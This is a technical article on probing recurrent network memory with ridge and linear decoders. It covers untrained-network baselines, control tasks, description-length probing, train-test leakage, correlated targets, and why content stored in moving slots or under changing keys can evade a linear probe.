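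Ballarin and colleagues recover the full capacity by avoiding the inverse. They use a singular value decomposition to find the directions that past inputs can occupy, and then ignore how much the state varies along each direction. They also prove that a linear network's capacity at each lag is the same for every suitable choice of $C$, so they can average the result over many random choices. They note that adding a penalty, as ridge regression does, doesn't solve the problem, because it changes the eigenvalues.

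Their method corrects the mathematics, but a probe's results still depend on the size of the variation. The recorded states contain rounding errors, and no readout can recover content much smaller than these errors. Noise inside the network has a similar effect. In the 2025 study *Neuronal correlations shape the scaling behavior of memory capacity*, the capacity of a noise-free linear network equals the number of units the readout uses, but with noisy units it grows more slowly than that number.

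### What the penalty hides

The consequence for ridge probes is easy to see in a ring of units, which Ballarin and colleagues analyse. The input enters the first unit, and at each step every unit passes its value on to the next, multiplied by a factor below 1. With 50 units and a factor of 0.9, unit $\tau + 1$ holds almost nothing but the input from $\tau$ steps ago. The capacity is the same, over 0.9999, at every lag from 0 to 49, but the variance of the units falls steeply along the ring. The table gives the results of the shrinkage formula for ridge regression with 80 recordings and $\lambda = 1$, the values from the coffee-shop study.

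| Lag | Capacity | Variance of the unit holding the input | Share of its contribution that ridge keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 0.9999 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | over 0.9999 | 0.12 | 91% |
| 20 | over 0.9999 | 0.015 | 54% |
| 30 | over 0.9999 | 0.0018 | 13% |
| 40 | over 0.9999 | 0.00022 | 1.7% |
| 49 | over 0.9999 | 0.000033 | 0.3% |

Shrinkage alone would leave the predictions perfectly correlated with the input, but the probe also picks up accidental correlations with the units near the start of the ring, which the penalty hardly shrinks. At lag 49 these correlations outweigh the real signal, and the probe would score near chance on content that the network holds almost perfectly.

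A much smaller $\lambda$ would recover the old inputs if the recordings were free of noise. But the probe has to multiply the last unit's value by about 175 to read it, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in that unit would become an error of about 1.75, which is larger than the input. A ridge probe therefore finds only content whose variance is large relative to $\lambda$, and lowering $\lambda$ helps only until the added error from noise outweighs the benefit.

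A ridge probe can score a trained network higher than an untrained one even when both hold the same information. For example, if training multiplied the values in the last unit by 100, the probe's score would jump.

### The scale of the input

Most recurrent networks are nonlinear, and their memory capacity also depends on the scale of the input. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025), in *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, studied random networks whose units respond linearly to small signals and level off at −1 or 1 for large ones. When the inputs are small enough, the network behaves like a linear one and has capacity $N$. When they are large enough, the current input outweighs what each unit receives from the other units, so every unit sits at −1 or 1 depending only on the current input, and the capacity is 1. In their simulations with different kinds of random weights,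 the capacity always eventually fell to 1 as the inputs grew.

They conclude that memory capacity has "no practical value". This is a fair objection to ranking network designs by total capacity, since changing the input scale can reverse the ranking. The objection is weaker when the task fixes the inputs and a researcher wants to know how well one network retains them at each lag. But an untrained network with the wrong weight or input scale could lose its inputs almost at once, which would make a trained network look impressive by comparison.

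A network that loses linear capacity may still represent nonlinear functions of past inputs, such as the product of the last two. Singh and colleagues describe a broader measure of capacity that counts these functions too. Its total can't exceed the number of units either, so recalling inputs trades off against computing with them.

### Untrained LSTMs as a baseline for language

An early comparison of trained and untrained networks showed a surprisingly small difference. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained LSTMs on four tasks, including translation and predicting the next word. They then froze the networks and fitted classifiers to predict grammatical labels from the hidden state at each word. The labels were either 45 parts of speech or 1,327 "supertags", which describe how a word can combine with its neighbours. The baselines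 were an LSTM with random weights and a rule that gives each word its most common label.

The table gives the accuracy of the best layer and model of each kind, for different amounts of labelled data. The full set had roughly 50,000 sentences.

| Labels | Data for the probe | Most common label | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | All | 89.9% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
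| Parts of speech | 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Parts of speech | 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertags | All | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

With all the data, the untrained LSTM scored within about 3 points of the best trained LSTM on parts of speech and within about 8 points on supertags. More than half of the best model's advantage over the simple rule therefore required no training. A researcher who had tested only the trained network might have credited training with the whole advantage.

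Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained LSTM merely preserved the neighbouring words, and that the classifier memorised which labels went with which combinations of words. They tested this by training classifiers to identify a nearby word from the hidden state, and the untrained LSTM beat every trained model. This is plausible because, with small random weights and zero biases, the LSTM's gates stay close to 0.5. Without new input, each cell therefore keeps about half of its content from one step to the next, which gives the network a short memory that is still long enough to hold the nearest words.

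The drop with less data fits the same explanation. The trained networks' lead on parts of speech grew from 3 points to 20 when the classifier was trained on only 1% of the sentences. That classifier encounters few of the combinations it needs to memorise, but the trained networks had already learned some of the grammar.

These percentages don't apply to ridge probes, because Zhang and Bowman's probes were neural networks with a hidden layer of 1,000 units. Such networks can learn that a label depends on a particular combination of words. A ridge probe is linear and can only add up separate evidence from each word, so it would probably recover less information from an untrained network.

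### Ridge probes before training

In *Streaming Recurrent Memory*, Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026) used ridge probes on untrained networks to test a new design. Their network, SRM, learns from each input as it arrives, without storing earlier inputs, so an error at the end of a sequence can't correct what the network wrote to memory at the beginning. They therefore left the rule for writing to memory random and fixed. SRM stores each symbol in a matrix memory under a key made from the current symbol, the previous symbol and a clock. A small separate vector tracks changes whose order matters. Training adjusts how the network reads the memory, how fast the memory fades, and how strongly each input changes the tracking vector.

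The researchers tested SRM and several other recurrent designs on ten tasks, each with 480 sequences of five to eight symbols. In some tasks the answer was a stored item, such as the symbol at a given position or the one that followed a given symbol. In others the network had to combine the inputs, for instance by adding them modulo 3 or by tracking an object hidden under one of three cups as the cups were swapped. After the last symbol, the network waited for 0, 100, 200 or 500 steps before it received the query. The researchers fitted a new ridge probe for each delay and repeated everything with ten random initialisations. For eight of the tasks, they scored the probe on held-out sequences and chose $\lambda$ by nested cross-validation.

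The untrained SRM did well on most tasks, partly because of its design. SRM writes neighbouring symbols together, so the probe could find which symbol followed another, and its key includes the clock, so the probe could find a symbol's position. The probe did worse on a task about rotations and reflections, and it failed on the cups task and on addition modulo 3 for every design. After training, SRM performed well on all three tasks.

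SRM's untrained memory records which symbol came at which position. The order of the swaps decides where the object ends up, so the memory contains, at least roughly, the information needed to determine its final location. A linear probe can't recover that location, because doing so would require working through the swaps. Elsayed and colleagues' suggestion that the missing information "is not present at initialization" therefore goes too far for SRM.

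An experiment with five cups also supports this reading. The researchers built a vector with a 1 for the cup holding the object and 0s for the others, and updated it to match each swap exactly. A linear probe read this vector perfectly at every sequence length. With SRM's own random updates, the probe's accuracy was near chance after six swaps.

The improvement after training is also hard to attribute to the memory alone. The trained networks produced their answers through a small neural network with a hidden layer, which is more powerful than a ridge probe, and they started with somewhat different fading rates. Fitting the same ridge probes to the trained states would show how much of the improvement came from changes in the memory.

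For the rotation task and for parity (whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones), the researchers fitted and scored the probe on the same 480 sequences, which were all the possible ones. A high score on parity therefore shows that a linear rule fits these sequences, but not that the rule could be learned from fewer of them. The poor result on rotations is more informative, since the probe did badly even on the sequences it was fitted on.

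On the seven tasks where the untrained SRM had high probe accuracy relative to the other designs, the trained SRM also outperformed them. In another experiment, SRM had to remember up to eight symbols, each paired with a direction, and turn in the paired direction when it saw a symbol again. Training never changed the rule for writing the pairs, yet SRM succeeded more than 99% of the time, which shows that a network can use content it never learned to store.

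### Using an untrained baseline

The untrained network should have the same design as the trained one, with weights drawn from the distribution used to initialize the trained network. Details such as the initial bias of an LSTM's forget gate matter because they determine how fast an untrained memory fades. The trained network's own starting weights are a good first choice, and testing several other random draws shows how much the score varies by chance. Everything else except $\lambda$ should stay the same, including the sequences, the split and the candidate set. The researcher should choose $\lambda$ separately for each network by cross-validation, since training can change the scale of the memory.

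If the trained network scores higher than the untrained one, training has made the content easier to decode with a linear probe and that amount of data. The trained network may retain more of the content, or it may hold the same content with larger variance, with less overlap from other inputs, or in a form closer to the target. Refitting both probes with more sequences and a wider range of $\lambda$ helps separate these cases. If the gap closes, that suggests the untrained network had the content too, but in a form that took more data to decode. A remaining gap suggests that the untrained network had lost the content or never held it in linear form.

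If the trained and untrained networks score the same, the design alone can explain the score, and the probe gives no evidence of learned storage. The trained network may still use the content, as SRM does. A lower score after training suggests that the network has learned to discard something or to hold it in a less accessible form.

The baseline is most useful for comparing content that the task needs with equally old content that it doesn't. An untrained network should not systematically store one of two names better than the other if both arrive equally long before the query. If a gap between them appears only after training, the network has learned what to keep. For the networks that Chen and colleagues trained on the subject question alone, the baseline would show how much of the subject's lead over the other roles came from learning.

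## Controls against decoding something other than the stored content

A probe can score higher on a trained network than on its untrained copy even if the network's memory doesn't store the target content. This can happen for four reasons, and each needs its own control. The probe may have memorised answers during fitting, or the test stories may resemble the training stories too closely. The answer may also be predictable without any memory, or the memory may store something that only correlates with the target.

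### When the probe memorises the answers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a 50-unit hidden state records that a poet is a regular customer. The same forty poets recur across the stories, half of them regulars, and a linear probe classifies every held-out story correctly. The hidden state may contain a pattern for "regular", or it may contain only the poet's name, and the probe may have learned from its training labels which names belong to regulars. If the forty names produce linearly independent patterns in the hidden state, a linear probe can fit any assignment of labels to those names.

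Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A control task keeps the recordings but gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Here the researcher would toss a coin once for each poet and give all of that poet's stories the resulting label. The network can't have learned the results of the tosses, so the probe can succeed only by recognising names and memorising their labels. A permutation test would miss the problem because it shuffles labels between stories, leaving the probe no consistent labels to memorise.

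Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They measured selectivity for probes that predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, and from those of an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors.

| Hidden states | Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
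| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained LSTM | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The two probes on layer 1 had nearly the same accuracy on the real task, but the neural network was far better at memorising random labels. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points. A penalty on squared weights, as in ridge regression, also improved selectivity at the right strength, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during fitting, did not.

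In the table, the untrained LSTM baseline came within 0.3 points of ELMo's second layer on parts of speech. But its control accuracy was about 10 points higher, which suggests that its probe relied more on recognising individual words.

### Objections to control tasks

Control accuracy depends on the memory as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that if accuracy depended on the probe alone, the probe should be able to learn the control task from any representation. Hewitt and Liang's results show that it can't, since the same kind of linear probe scored from 65% to 76% depending on which hidden states it read.

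A high control score requires a memory that identifies the word. If the question is whether the network's memory still contains the poet's name, a high control score is evidence that it does. A control task is useful when the target is a property of the name, such as whether the poet is a regular.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between a probe that reads out information and one that learns the task. They define probing as estimating how much information a representation carries about the target, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. They also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language, and that control tasks remove ambiguity by always giving the same label to a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb.

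One control estimates how much information a representation carries about a label, then subtracts the information available from the word alone. This was tested on BERT, a transformer language model, in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT gave higher estimates than ordinary word vectors in only five. For grammatical relations, it gave higher estimates in all eleven, but by at most 12% of the total uncertainty about the label.

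Pimentel and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of their definition of information. If every sentence produces a different representation, a perfect probe could recover the whole sentence from it, so the representation contains exactly as much information as the sentence. With unlimited numerical precision, the same would be true of most recurrent memories, even those that forget badly, so information in this sense can't be used to distinguish good memories from bad ones. They therefore recommend studying how easily a probe can extract the content. A ridge probe trained on limited data measures one version of this ease of extraction.

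*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that selectivity and the information measure have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy, a score that takes the probe's confidence into account. In practice, the two criteria ranked probes quite differently, with rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.16 in three languages. Selectivity computed from accuracy agreed no better with selectivity computed from cross-entropy, so the choice of score matters at least as much as the choice of criterion.

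A simpler control for a memory probe is to test it on names that never appeared in its training stories, since it can't have memorised labels for them. If the probe still recognises regulars, the memory must contain some information about them, although that information could come from the input, for example if the regulars' name vectors resemble each other.

### Counting the effort a probe needs

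Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it takes to communicate the answers to someone who already has the recordings. In their online version, the sender and receiver proceed in blocks:

1. The sender transmits the first block of answers without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible answers.
2. Both sides fit the same probe to the answers sent so far.
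3. The sender encodes the next block using the probe's predicted probabilities, so that an answer with probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
4. They refit the probe to all the answers so far, and continue until none are left.

The total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(y_{t_i+1}, \dots, y_{t_{i+1}})$$

where $t_i$ is the number of answers sent by the end of block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $p_i$ is the probability that the probe fitted to those $t_i$ answers gives to the next block. The code is short if the probe predicts well after only a few examples. A probe that has to memorise a label for each word needs many examples, and the early blocks are expensive.

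Voita and Titov compared accuracy with description length on ELMo's word vectors, before any LSTM layer, using a neural network as the probe. Accuracy was higher on the control task (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), which would suggest that the vectors encode random labels better than grammar. Description length, where shorter is better, ranked the tasks correctly, with 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the control labels. Across ten probe designs, accuracy favoured the control task in eight and description length favoured it in none.

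Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. On a larger set of part-of-speech labels, probes reached 97.8% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word vectors. The code lengths were 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the random one.

A ridge decoder that ranks names doesn't produce probabilities, so the researcher would first have to convert its similarities into probabilities over the candidates. If the decoder gave all 80 candidates equal probability, encoding each answer would take 6.3 bits. Plotting the ranking score for 10, 20, 40 and 80 training stories gives much the same information with less work.

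A short description length shows that the link between memory and answer is easy to learn, but not where that link comes from. The description length will also be short if the word's position in the story predicts the answer.

### Leakage between training and test data

Splitting recordings at random puts near copies of test recordings into the training set. If 80% of recordings are used for training, a recording from the middle of a story has at least one immediate neighbour in the training set 96% of the time. Splitting decisions from games at random has the same problem. *SkyNet* (2026) fits ridge probes to 44,179 decisions by card-playing agents, but these come from only 150 games, about 295 decisions each, so all decisions from a game should go into the same set.

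Keeping sequences whole is not enough if different sequences have similar content. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined two methods that produce realistic pictures of what a person is looking at. Both use linear regression to predict image and text features from a brain scan, then give the features to an image generator. The training and test photographs came from the same set of about 40 clusters, such as giraffes, airplanes and tennis. A decoder could therefore do well by recognising the cluster and letting the generator fill in a plausible picture.

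The researchers first checked whether the predicted features could pick out the photograph a person had seen from a list that also contained all 8,859 training photographs. Accuracy was close to 0%. Including the training photographs biases the test against the right answer, but this can't fully explain the result, because features from an image-recognition network, also predicted from brain activity, did moderately well on the same test.

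They then removed one cluster at a time from the training data and tested the decoder on photographs from that cluster. For comparison, they used a training set of the same size that included all the clusters. The decoder had to choose the right cluster out of 40, so guessing would score 2.5%. When the test cluster was left out of training, accuracy fell substantially for every cluster and was often 0%. The decoder's predictions tended to fall in clusters from its training data.

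Yet pairwise accuracy, for which the decoder only has to prefer the right photograph to one other test photograph, often stayed above the chance level of 50%. As with the ranking score, a decoder can do well on this measure by getting only the general category right. If the test set has $k$ equally common categories, and the decoder guesses within a category but is right with probability $q$ between categories, its expected accuracy is

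$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right) q$$

With two categories and $q = 1$ this is 75%, and with 40 categories it is almost 99%.

More varied training data can enable a decoder to identify kinds of content it wasn't trained on. In simulations by Shirakawa and colleagues, a ridge decoder trained on few clusters never identified a new one, but with enough clusters it identified new ones as well as familiar ones. The number of clusters it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of target dimensions, and adding more examples of the same clusters did not help.

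The equivalent control for a memory probe is to hold out names as well as stories. Chen and colleagues did this by drawing new names for every story. If the probe still scores well, it is doing more than picking from the names in its training data. It may still rely on something that all the stories share, such as the frame words or the order of events.

### Answers that need no memory

Sometimes the target is predictable from the current input or from the time step. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) uses probes to test whether video models encode whether the video so far is enough to answer a question. In one version of the data, all the "not enough" examples came from before the evidence appeared, so later moments in the video were usually labeled "enough". A baseline given only the elapsed time scored between 0.686 and 0.819, and balancing the timing lowered this to between 0.579 and 0.683.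 The dataset-building software also checks how well each nuisance variable predicts the label and stops if any of them predicts it too well.

A researcher can check a memory probe by fitting the same kind of ridge decoder to the current word, the position in the story and the plot, and comparing its score with the score from memory. Including the last few words also helps, since the coffee-shop stories end with the subject's name.

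Subtracting one score from the other can be misleading. Suppose the input and the memory each let the decoder identify the right name in half of the stories, but in different halves. The difference is zero even though the memory adds a lot. *Conditional probing* (2021) solves this by fitting one probe to the baseline features alone and another to the baseline and the representation together. Any improvement must come from something the baseline features didn't supply in a form the probe could use. With ridge regression, it helps to choose a separate penalty for each set of features, because a few input features can otherwise have little influence on the fit alongside 2,500 memory entries.

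The baseline should use only the information available to the network without memory at the moment it is probed, not the whole story. If every story has the same plot and the poet is always named in the seventh word, a linear probe on the full text can identify the poet perfectly from that word, and no probe of the network's memory could score higher.

Researchers have also adapted control tasks to test whether probes rely on position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so position alone is informative. One control gives every state at a given position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by working out the position. Another shuffles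 the real labels among states at the same position, so only position remains informative. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, with an average AUC gain of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

As a control, *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between sequences but keeps each sequence's labels in order. It tests transformers and Mamba on state-tracking tasks such as parity and nested brackets. For the brackets, guessing from position alone gives 24.2% accuracy. The control probes stayed within about 0.1 points of that, while the real probes reached 100%. Position alone therefore doesn't explain the real probes' accuracy, although they might still be decoding something else that changes along with the bracket state.

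A small set of possible answers can also inflate a probe's score. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether probes could recover the colour of an object from the hidden states of six language models, and counted a prediction as correct if the right word was among the top ten. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could score well just by learning which words are colours. The real probes scored at least 0.82, but the control probes matched or beat them in all six models. In one Llama model, the real probe scored 0.824 and the control 0.882.

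Random labels can't expose every shortcut in the input. *Excess Separability* (2026) looks for signs that a language model encountered a benchmark during training by comparing its hidden states on two sets of questions. A probe might separate the sets because of differences in wording, so the method also requires comparing the probe with the strongest classifier a researcher can build from surface differences alone.

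Another control divides the target into visible and hidden parts. In *SkyNet*, a probe could predict much of the game state from the face-up cards, so the informative targets are the total values of the face-down cards and of the opponent's hidden cards. The baseline agent's hidden states did not give a positive $R^2$ on either total, and only one of the redesigned agents had a positive $R^2$ on both.

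### Targets correlated with what the network stores

A memory may store something closely related to the target without storing the target itself. For example, in the delayed cue-discrimination task described in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025), the network receives one of two cues, waits, and then responds on the matching output channel. It needs to remember only which cue it received.

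*The Cue or not the Cue?* (2025) tests whether recurrent networks reduce the cue to a binary category or keep its exact value. The researchers trained networks using only two cue values and fitted linear probes to their activity during the delay. The probes accurately reconstructed continuous cue values across experimental conditions and memory mechanisms, so the networks had kept more detail than the task required.

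A probe that decodes only the category cannot show whether the memory holds the exact value or just the category. If the memory holds the exact value, a linear classifier can still recover the category by checking whether the value is above or below the midpoint. Decoding the exact value is more informative, but the score can be high even if the memory holds only the category. Suppose the cues are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the memory holds only their sign. The best prediction is then 0.5 for every positive cue and −0.5 for every negative one, which explains 75% of the variance. A better test is to compute $R^2$ separately for the positive and the negative cues, because $R^2$ would be zero in both groups if the memory held only the sign.

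The paper interprets the result as a preference for complete representations over efficient ones. The evidence for this is weak because training included only two cue values, so the networks were never rewarded or penalised for how they treated values in between. Untrained networks also preserve recent inputs, so the detail may come from the network's architecture rather than from training. Running the same probes on untrained networks, and on networks trained to categorise a continuous range of cues, would help to test whether the preference is real.

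Similar doubts apply to beliefs. When a network can't observe the true state of its environment, the best it can do is work out how likely each possible state is from everything it has observed. These probabilities are called a belief state. *Echo of Bayes* (2025) examines recurrent agents in two environments where the researchers know the true state but the agents do not. Probes on the agents' hidden states reconstructed belief states that closely matched the correct ones. The researchers had hypothesised that the agents' memories carry out approximate Bayesian inference.

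But a probe can also decode beliefs from a network that stores something simpler. For example, an observer might get two independent reports of whether a hidden coin shows heads or tails, each correct 80% of the time. If both reports are heads, the probability of heads is 94%. If they disagree, it is 50%, and if both are tails, it is 6%. A memory that holds only the latest report explains 68% of the variance in this belief. A memory that only counts reports of heads predicts it perfectly, without storing how reliable the reports are. To show that a network tracks beliefs, a researcher should compare it with both kinds of memory, in an environment where tracking beliefs would give different results from either one. The researcher could vary how reliable the reports are or let the coin turn over between them.

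*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* found belief information in a recurrent network trained only to estimate future reward, provided the network had enough capacity. The need for capacity doesn't establish that the network stored beliefs rather than raw observations, because a larger network can also retain more of those observations.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trains a language model on text influenced by a hidden variable with eight states, then uses ridge regression to predict an ideal observer's beliefs about that variable from the model's hidden states. The regression recovered the beliefs. In one control model, the regression identified the current state better than chance but predicted the beliefs poorly. Recovering the probabilities of all eight states is therefore stronger evidence of a belief than identifying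 the most likely one.

A researcher can also measure how well a probe could do using the correlation alone. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) did this for recurrent networks that learned to stabilise a simulated system while observing only part of its state. The question was whether the hidden state encodes the co-state, which measures how much the best achievable future cost would change if the system's state changed slightly. The co-state is closely related to the system's state, and a linear model given the true state predicted the optimal co-state with an $R^2$ of 0.870.

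A GRU trained only on reward had a probe $R^2$ of 0.870, which is high but no better than the linear model. The LSTM's was lower, at 0.727. Of the six designs, only S6, the type of layer used in Mamba, clearly exceeded its comparison, with 0.909. When Leeftink and colleagues added a training objective that pushed the hidden state towards an estimate of the co-state, the GRU's $R^2$ rose to 0.950.

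If the probe beats the linear model, the memory does more than track the state in linear form. But it could still hold a general mix of nonlinear functions of the state, some of which even an untrained network can compute. Adding squares and products of the state variables to the comparison model would make the test stricter.

### The order for a coffee-shop story

An early mistake can spoil every later comparison. If the split leaks, for example, the trained and untrained networks may both score near 1, and the gap between them will look small whatever training did. For a probe that looks for the poet's name, a sensible order is:

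1. **Check the stories before recording anything.** Try to predict the poet from the position, the current word and the plot. If that works, rewrite the stories so that names appear at different positions and the last scene doesn't repeat the answer.
2. **Fix the split and the candidates.** Keep each story whole, use different names for training and testing, and rank the poet against the other names in the same story.
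3. **Fit the decoder and measure chance.** Shuffle the names among the roles within each training story and refit. If the real score is no higher, there is no sign of a link between name and role for the other controls to explain.
4. **Add the input-only decoder.** Fit it to the last few words, then to those words and the memory together. If the memory adds nothing, the probe may be finding only recent input.
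5. **Run the untrained network** on the same stories, with its own $\lambda$.
6. **Test the closest rival explanation,** which here is position. Compare a decoder for the role with one for the position on a plot that neither has encountered.
7. **Use a control task if the target is a property of the poet,** such as being a regular. Test on unseen poets first. If there are too few poets for that, compare the score with one for randomly assigned properties.

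## Stored content that the decoder misses

A decoder can score at chance on a memory that holds the answer, and the network's own behaviour can show that the answer is there. Suppose a coffee-shop network correctly answers "qpoet" with "chris" after one story and "dana" after another. When the query arrives, the network has only the query and its memory to work from. The query is the same in both cases, so identical memory states would have produced identical answers. A network that always answers correctly must therefore have the poet's name in its memory, even if a probe fails to find it.

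This argument from success assumes that the name is no longer in the input and that the network can't guess it. It also shows only that the name is somewhere in the memory, so a probe of one component, such as an LSTM's hidden state, can fail because the name is in another. Brains may also divide memory between components. *A functional spiking-neuron model of activity-silent working memory in humans* (Pals, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) presents a model that encodes an item in the firing of neurons but maintains it in the strengths of the connections between them. During the silent period, a decoder that reads only the firing could miss the stored item.

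### What success proves about memory

A theorem by Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, makes the argument precise for agents that choose actions. The agent faces several environments and has to work out from experience which one it is in. Its memory can be any function of its history, and it chooses actions using only that memory and its current goal. Suppose two environments lead to the same visible situation, but the good actions in one are all bad in the other. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must then have different distributions of memory states there. The distance between the distributions is at least

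$$1 - \eta_1 - \eta_2, \qquad \eta_i = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_i}\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}$$

The distance is total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The agent's total reward falls short of the best possible by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, and a wrong action in the shared situation loses at least $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ in reward. Good agents reach that situation at step $t_i$ with probability at least $\rho$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If good agents always reach it, discounting is negligible, and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is at most 5% of $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$, the distance is at least 0.9. The best possible classifier could then tell two equally likely environments apart at least 95% of the time.

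That classifier need not be linear. The proof uses the agent's own action-choosing layers as the decoder, since they must favour different actions in the two environments. Those layers can be arbitrarily complex, so a ridge probe could still score at chance. The theorem also covers only differences that matter for the choice of action. A second theorem guarantees a decoder for how the environment responds to each action, but it assumes that the memory is already sufficient to predict the values of a set of extra test goals. The decoder in its proof is essentially a lookup table from memory states to outcomes.

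Yamin and colleagues illustrate the theory with a small maze in which a corridor leads to a fork. In half of the episodes, the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to predict the maze version from the agents' internal states at the fork. On the first visit, accuracy was 0.48 for every agent. In this case, the chance-level score does mean that the states lacked the information, because nothing in the corridor reveals the version. After an agent had entered one arm and returned to the fork, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 for the agents with memory and 0.50 for the one without.

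These results fit the general idea, but the maze can't test the theorem. On the first visit every agent has to guess, so in at least one version of the maze it guesses wrong at least half the time. The loss from those wrong guesses alone is more than the theorem allows for a near-optimal agent. The theorem doesn't cover later visits, because the best route never returns to the fork.

### An item that moves between slots

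The most mundane reason for a low score is that the content is never in the same place twice. Imagine a buffer with $S$ slots that each hold a different random item, where all items have mean zero and the same variance. The poet's name is equally likely to be in any slot. A probe on the flattened buffer has to give each slot the same weights in every story, and no slot deserves more weight than another. With unlimited data, the best it can do is average them:

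$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} x_j$$

The prediction contains $1/S$ of the right name and $1/S$ of every other item. As a share of the name's variance, the error is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^2 + \frac{S-1}{S^2} = 1 - \frac{1}{S}$$

so the probe explains only $1/S$ of the variance, although the buffer holds a perfect copy of the name. The table shows what this does to the other measures if the items are vectors of 50 numbers.

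| Slots | Variance explained | Cosine similarity with the right name | Ranking score against names not in the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 17% | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.8% | 0.09 | 0.67 |

The ranking score against the other names in the buffer is 0.5 in every row, so a linear probe can't distinguish this buffer from a memory that has kept only the sum of the names. The figures in the table are for a probe trained on unlimited data. With 128 slots and only 80 training stories, the score would be indistinguishable from chance even against names outside the buffer.

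The probe can still recover a name that moves between slots if the other slots contain only zeros, because adding up all the slots then gives the name exactly. Other stored items interfere with this sum because the probe can't weight them differently from the name.

This problem probably didn't affect the slot network of Chen and colleagues much, since it tended to use particular slots for particular roles and the decoding stories all shared one plot. A network that wrote each name to the next free slot would be harder to probe across several plots. Fitting the probe only to the slot that received the name would avoid this difficulty, but a high score would not show that anything in the buffer marks the name as the poet's, because the researcher supplied that information by choosing the slot.

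### An item stored under a key

A matrix memory raises a similar problem, with keys in place of slots. With the key written first, the simplest version is

$$C = \sum_i k_i v_i^T$$

Consider a memory with just one pair, so that the entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is $k_a v_b$. A linear probe can use this entry to predict $v_b$ only if the two are correlated. If keys and values are independent and the values average zero, their covariance is

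$$E[k_a v_b \cdot v_b] = E[k_a]\,E[v_b^2]$$

If the network uses a new random key in every sequence, and the keys average zero, every entry of the matrix has zero covariance with the stored value. The best linear prediction is then the same for every sequence, and more data can't improve it. But anyone who has the key can read the value directly from the matrix.

The problem disappears when every sequence uses the same key. Multiplying the matrix by a fixed key gives weighted sums of its entries, which a ridge probe can learn. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses this fact to construct linear probes directly from a description of a network's state as a sum of products, each combining a content vector with a fixed role vector. The roles include positions in a sequence and parts of a sentence. A probe can also work when only part of the key is constant, as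 in the coffee-shop fast weights, where the shared frame words supplied that part. But if all the pairs in a memory have the same constant part, the probe can recover only the sum of the values.

When keys change, the researcher can do the lookup first and fit the probe to the result. Multiplying the memory by the first key, with all keys of length 1, gives

$$k_1^T C = v_1^T + \sum_{i \neq 1} (k_1^T k_i)\, v_i^T$$

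Reading the memory with a key returns the right value plus interference from the others. For random keys in $d$ dimensions, the squared overlap between two keys averages $1/d$. With $n$ key-value pairs whose values are independent and equally large, the cosine similarity between the result and the right value is about $1/\sqrt{1 + (n-1)/d}$. For 32 pairs and 64 dimensions that is 0.82, which is more than enough for a ridge probe. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* takes this approach with the mLSTM's own stored keys.

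*SWGDN* (2026) attributes part of the interference to the additive rule, which adds each new pair regardless of what the memory already returns for its key. DeltaNet's update avoids this, but a new pair can still disturb readings for earlier keys that overlap with the new key.

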